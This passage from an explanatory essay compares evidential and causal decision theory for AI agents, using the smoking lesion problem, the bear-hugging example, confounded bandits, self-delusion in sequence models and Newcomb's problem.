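The causal values differ by 1, the pleasure of petting a kitten. In the evidential values, a 60-point difference in the chance of infection outweighs that pleasure. Everitt and colleagues consider petting the right choice.

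### The bears in the same terms

The bear problem has the same parts, with the behaviour policy as the link between the hidden cause and the act.

| Part of the problem | Smoking lesion | Bears |
|---|---|---|
| Common cause | The lesion | The kind of bear |
| Act | Smoking | Hugging |
| Link from cause to act | The inclination to smoke | The behaviour policy |
| Outcome | Cancer | Reward |
| Pattern in the records | Smokers get more cancer | Hugs earn 0.85 on average |
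| Result of setting the act | The risk of cancer stays the same | Hugs earn 0.25 on average |

Unlike smoking in the story, which has no effect on cancer, a hug does affect the reward, by an amount that depends on the bear. The correlation also makes hugging look better than it is, whereas it makes smoking look worse. But in both cases the calculation makes the same error of weighting the hidden states by P(s | a) instead of P(s).

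A planner with a non-causal partial model sends the agent into the forest instead of leaving it at home for a reward of 0.6. It therefore seems to reason as evidential decision theory recommends. If the theory does endorse this reasoning, the example counts heavily against the theory.

### Which hugs do the records describe?

A defender of evidential decision theory can reply that the agent should take into account everything it knows, including how it came to choose the act. The records describe hugs by an agent that was looking at the bear. The planner's hug comes from a plan that fixes the action before anyone has seen the bear. Applying Bayes' rule to the planner's own policy ψ gives

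P(s | hug, chosen by the planner) = p(s) ψ(hug) / Σₛ′ p(s′) ψ(hug) = p(s)

The term ψ(hug) is the same for both bears, so it cancels. The probability of a teddy stays at 50% and the evidential value of the hug is 0.25, so the agent stays at home. On this view, the planner's mistake was to apply a figure about the old agent's hugs to its own hugs.

*What's Wrong with Evidential Decision Theory?*, an online essay, makes a similar point about smoking. Suppose that people who enjoy smoking but give it up get cancer as often as lifelong smokers. Then not smoking is evidence of a lower cancer risk if you abstain because you dislike tobacco, but it is no evidence either way if you abstain to avoid cancer.

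An agent might be unsure whether the planner is really in control. Say there is a probability λ that its old habits will decide what it does with the bear, and that it is equally likely to hug under either. The expected reward, given that it hugs, is then

0.85λ + 0.25(1 − λ) = 0.25 + 0.6λ

This exceeds 0.6 only if λ is above 7/12, or about 58%. Even an agent certain that it will follow its old habits should stay at home, because it would earn only 0.425 per visit. The figure of 0.85 applies only to visits that end in a hug, and the agent can't identify those in advance.

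The reply shows that 0.85 is the wrong figure for the planner's hugs, but not what the right figure is. As the earlier example of two forests showed, records of actions and rewards alone aren't enough to work out what blind hugs would earn, even if the agent knows that its policy has changed.

Critics may also object that the reply depends on causal knowledge, since the agent has to know that the bear didn't influence the planner. An evidential theorist can describe this as a belief about correlation, namely that hugging is uncorrelated with the kind of bear when the agent chooses blindly. Either way, the planner needs information about how the action was chosen, and a non-causal partial model has no input for that.

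### When the agent knows its own inclination

Ellery Eells defended evidential decision theory in another way in the early 1980s. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, explains the argument. A common cause can lead a rational person to smoke only by giving them beliefs and desires that make smoking look best. Someone who knows their own beliefs and desires therefore already has all the evidence that the act of smoking could provide. Philosophers call this the tickle defence, because the hidden cause produces something the agent can notice, such as a tickle. Writing t for the tickle, the claim is that

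P(s | t, a) = P(s | t)

Suppose the parasite works by producing an urge to pet kittens, which 80% of infected people and 20% of healthy people feel. Whether a person acts on the urge depends on nothing else connected with the parasite.

| | Chance of infection | Value of petting | Value of not petting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feels the urge | 80% | −7 | −8 |
| Doesn't feel it | 20% | −1 | −2 |

Petting is now better by 1 in both rows, as in the causal calculation. The urge itself is bad news, but refusing to pet the kitten doesn't change that.

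The intended action plays the same role in the bear example, because once the model receives it, the executed action gives no further information about the bear.

The comparison has limits. Eells has to assume that people choose according to their beliefs and desires and know what these are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports David Lewis and John Pollock's objection that decision theory should also give good advice to people who lack this self-knowledge. The designers of an agent with a split policy don't need the assumption, because they can make the action depend on z alone and save z. But a person notices the tickle before choosing, while a planner still at home has to predict what it will intend in the forest and average over the possibilities.

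Both cases also depend on positivity, which exploration provides in the bear case. Everitt and colleagues similarly require an agent's model of the world to give every available action a nonzero probability, because the agent can't condition on an action with probability zero.

Huttegger discusses a further problem that Brian Skyrms raised for the tickle defence. People may learn what they are inclined to do only by thinking the decision through. Skyrms used a different example, but the problem also arises with the kitten. At first, the chance of infection is 80% if the agent pets it and 20% if it doesn't, so the agent leans towards not petting. As the agent becomes surer of its choice, it learns more about its inclination, and the gap between the two chances narrows. Not petting is better only while the gap is more than 10 percentage points. Once the gap narrows to that, the options tie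 and deliberation stops, leaving the agent fairly sure that it won't pet the kitten.

Huttegger replies that a tie is no reason to stop thinking, since the agent can still learn about its own attitudes. In his model, the gap keeps closing until the agent settles on the causal option. He accepts that this can fail when something other than the agent's beliefs and desires influences its choice. The split policy has the same weakness, because z no longer accounts for the action if a safety override cancels some of the hugs.

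### Decisions that undermine themselves

Richard Jeffrey, who developed evidential decision theory, proposed testing whether a decision is ratifiable, meaning that the act still looks best under the probabilities the agent would have after finally deciding on it. An agent that has decided not to pet the kitten has a 20% chance of infection, which makes petting worth −1 and not petting worth −2, so the decision fails the test. An agent that has decided to pet the kitten has an 80% chance of infection, which makes petting worth −7 and not petting worth −8, so that decision passes.

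Jeffrey's test separates deciding on an act from performing it, much as the split policy separates the intended action from the executed one. If we treat intentions as decisions, and intentions are right 90% of the time, both possible decisions in the forest are ratifiable because the planner does best to follow the intention, whichever it is.

If intentions are right only 10% of the time, neither decision is ratifiable, because making either one gives the agent a reason to do the opposite. Philosophers call this decision instability. In their standard example, a man in Damascus wants to avoid Death, who is good at predicting where the man will be. Whether he decides to stay or to flee to Aleppo, his decision is evidence that Death will be in the city he chose.

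The causal partial model avoids this instability because z is the output of the first half of the policy, which stays fixed. When the planner reverses a bad intention, it doesn't form a new one that changes the probabilities again. In Jeffrey's test, the final decision is evidence, so every change of mind changes the probabilities.

Jeffrey later conceded that the ratifiability test doesn't always make evidential decision theory agree with causal decision theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, James Joyce argues that the reasons for using the test are causal in any case.

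### Keeping the intention as evidence

The casino described earlier is a case where the agent should use its inclination as evidence and then act against it. It comes from Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl (2015), in *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders*, who give these payout rates:

| Gambler | Drawn to | Chance of winning there | Chance of winning at the other machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sober | The machine that isn't blinking | 10% | 50% |
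| Drunk | The blinking machine | 20% | 40% |
| Average | | 15% | 45% |

Gamblers don't know about this pattern, but each one knows which machine they are about to play. Writing z for that machine, the rule that Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl propose is to choose the a that maximizes

E(y | z, do(a))

where y is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. The rule treats the inclination as evidence about the hidden state, while the act itself provides none.

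In a second version of the game, three ways of using the data lead to three different strategies. Gamblers are again equally likely to be drawn to either machine, but the payouts are different:

| About to play | Chance of winning there | Chance of winning after switching |
|---|---|---|
| Machine 1 | 40% | 60% |
| Machine 2 | 15% | 30% |

In records of ordinary play, machine 1 pays out 40% of the time and machine 2 pays out 15% of the time. But a gambler who always played machine 1 would win only 35% of the time. In an experiment that assigned gamblers to machines at random, machine 2 would do better, paying out 37.5% of the time. A gambler who always plays the machine they were not inclined to choose wins 45% of the time.

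Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl simulated both games in 1,000 runs of 1,000 plays each. They used Thompson sampling, a standard method that chooses each option with a probability equal to its current estimated chance of being the best. The table gives the average number of wins lost per run, compared with always choosing the better machine.

| Method | First game | Second game |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the inclination | 150 | 84 |
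| Uses the inclination | 11 | 13 |
| Uses the inclination and records of ordinary play | 1 | 5 |

Most of the improvement comes from using the inclination. The records then save some exploration, because they already show how often gamblers win when they follow it.

### Sequence models that learn from their own actions

A model can also make this mistake with actions it has really taken. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) examines sequence models that are used to choose actions. These models learn to predict what comes next in a record.

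In the simplest example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model trained on records of the expert's choices and their results, but without the prize's location, correctly learns that opening a box always leads to the prize. When the model then has to choose, it picks each box half the time, as the expert did, and predicts a prize with certainty whichever box it picks, although the true chance is 50%.

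The remedy that Ortega and colleagues propose is to treat the model's own past actions as set and to treat only what it observes as evidence. Writing θ for the hidden fact and o for the observation that follows action a, the two ways of updating are

P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) P(a | θ) P(o | θ, a)

P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) P(o | θ, a)

When a model treats its own action as evidence, it updates its beliefs using the probability that an informed expert would have taken that action. Treating the action as an intervention leaves this probability out, because the model took the action without the expert's information.

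Over many steps, the first formula can make a model more confident in a choice that keeps failing. Ortega and colleagues give an example with five slot machines. The best one pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert plays the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. Suppose the model starts by giving each machine a 20% chance of being the best, then plays machine 3 and loses. If it counts its own choice as evidence, the probability that machine 3 is the best rises to 33%. If it treats the choice as set, the probability falls to about 8%. Counting the choice as evidence multiplies the odds of machine 3 against any other machine by 6, while the loss divides them by only 3.

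With the first formula, the model settled on the wrong machine in two of three simulated runs of 20 plays each. With the second, it explored more and ended up mostly playing the best machine in all three of its runs. These few runs only illustrate the problem, but the calculation shows why a model can get stuck.

Ortega and colleagues argue that language models can have the same problem when they treat their own earlier words as if an informed person had written them. In an imagined conversation, a fast-food assistant tells a customer that the menu has cheeseburgers, accepts the correction that it has tacos, and then says cheeseburgers again when asked once more. The researchers expect the error to be small when the observations reveal most of the hidden information.

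To learn to use the second formula, the model chooses its own action during training, and the expert then shows what they would have done. The training program adjusts the model towards the expert's choice but keeps the model's own action in the history. The expert must be available during training. Recorded demonstrations are not enough, because once the model opens a different box from the one in the record, the record no longer shows what happens next.

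Although a footnote in the paper describes these errors as unrelated to observational confounding, the example of the boxes has the same structure as the bears. In both, an informed agent produced the records and an uninformed one now chooses. The main difference is how the error spreads. A planner with a non-causal model misjudges an imagined future, while the sequence model carries a false conclusion from its real past into its next choice. Models that choose actions by conditioning on a high return make a related mistake, since in a random environment they can mistake good luck for the result of good actions.

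### One action or a whole policy

An evidential agent that plans several steps ahead has to decide which of its choices count as evidence. In Everitt and colleagues' terms, an action-evidential agent predicts each observation from its actions up to that point, while a policy-evidential agent also takes into account what its policy would do later.

The difference shows up in AvoidFuzzyBear even if the model includes the bear. Suppose the agent's model of its own behaviour comes from the old policy, which was right about 90% of the bears. The rules then give these values:

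| Plan | Action-evidential | Policy-evidential | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visit, then hug any bear | 0.25 | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| Visit, then hug only teddies | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Stay at home | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Before it has seen anything, the policy-evidential agent treats its plan to hug any bear as evidence that it will meet a teddy. Everitt and colleagues reduce this problem by allowing only policies that the agent would still want to follow at each later step. The agent would rather run if it met a grizzly, so it can't adopt the plan to hug any bear and stays at home instead.

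A model with overshoot removes this protection. Because the model doesn't include the bear, a simulated agent never sees a grizzly and changes its mind. Both evidential rules then give the plan a value of 0.85, while the causal value remains 0.25.

In an example by Everitt and colleagues, the action-evidential and policy-evidential rules lead to different choices. An agent that may carry the parasite can pay 4 for a doctor to remove it. If the agent doesn't pay, it may later meet a kitten, which it would refuse to pet. Under the action-evidential rule, skipping the doctor has a value of −4.3, so the agent pays. Under the policy-evidential rule, the value is −3.5, so the agent skips the doctor. Everitt and colleagues explain that the policy-evidential agent treats its willingness to refuse a kitten as evidence of good health, even before it meets one.

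This result depends on how the calculation treats an infected agent that falls ill without meeting a kitten. In the model, the agent still makes a choice, which has no consequences and only a 50% chance of matching the policy. Conditioning on the policy therefore makes this kind of illness look less likely. Without that choice, the policy-evidential value of skipping the doctor would be −5.1, and both agents would pay.

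Causal decision theory doesn't need separate rules for setting one action and setting the agent's whole policy. Everitt and colleagues prove that setting the later actions doesn't change the prediction of the next observation.

### When the world responds to the policy

Once the agent knows z, the evidential and causal values of each action are the same, and the agent stays home in AvoidFuzzyBear under either decision theory. The success of the backdoor correction therefore does not support one theory over the other. Both kinds of agent also need a record of z. An evidential agent uses it as part of its evidence, and a causal agent uses it to work out the effects of actions from the data.

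The theories still disagree in Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. The agent can take only an opaque box, or take it along with a transparent box that contains $1,000. A reliable predictor has already put $1 million in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and has otherwise left it empty.

Everitt and colleagues calculate that, with a predictor that is right 99% of the time, taking one box has an evidential value of $990,000 and taking both has a value of $11,000. Under the evidential theory, taking one box is better as long as the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time. Under the causal theory, taking both is always better, because the contents are already fixed and taking both adds $1,000. They cite a 2009 survey of 931 respondents, in which 31.4% favoured taking both boxes and 21.3% favoured taking one.

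Recording an intention may not settle this disagreement. If the predictor bases its prediction on the agent's whole decision process, including how the planner will override its intentions, the final act can still be evidence about the prediction after z is known. Huttegger's reconciliation fails for the same reason when the predictor knows more about the agent's choice than the agent does.

The backdoor correction also assumes that changing the policy doesn't change the environment. Suppose a forest keeper reads the agent's program before each visit. If the program hugs every bear, the keeper releases a teddy 90% of the time. Under the old program, the keeper released teddies and grizzlies equally often. A causal partial model trained on the old data would value hugging every bear at 0.25, so the agent would stay home for a reward of 0.6. But an agent that switched to hugging every bear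 would average 0.85. The non-causal model would also predict 0.85, but only by coincidence.

As in Lucas's economy, recording the reasons for past actions doesn't show how others will respond to a new policy. Designers could find out by running several policies and recording how often the keeper releases a teddy under each. They could then choose the policy before the keeper reads it. This would be rational under both theories, because the choice of policy would affect which bear appears.

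Everitt and colleagues give a similar example in which an agent can pay $300,000 for a contract that penalises it for taking both boxes. If the predictor has not yet made its prediction, the causal agent signs, because signing will cause the predictor to put the million in the box. The evidential agent refuses, because it expects to take one box anyway. If the prediction has already been made, the causal agent has no reason to sign and takes both boxes.
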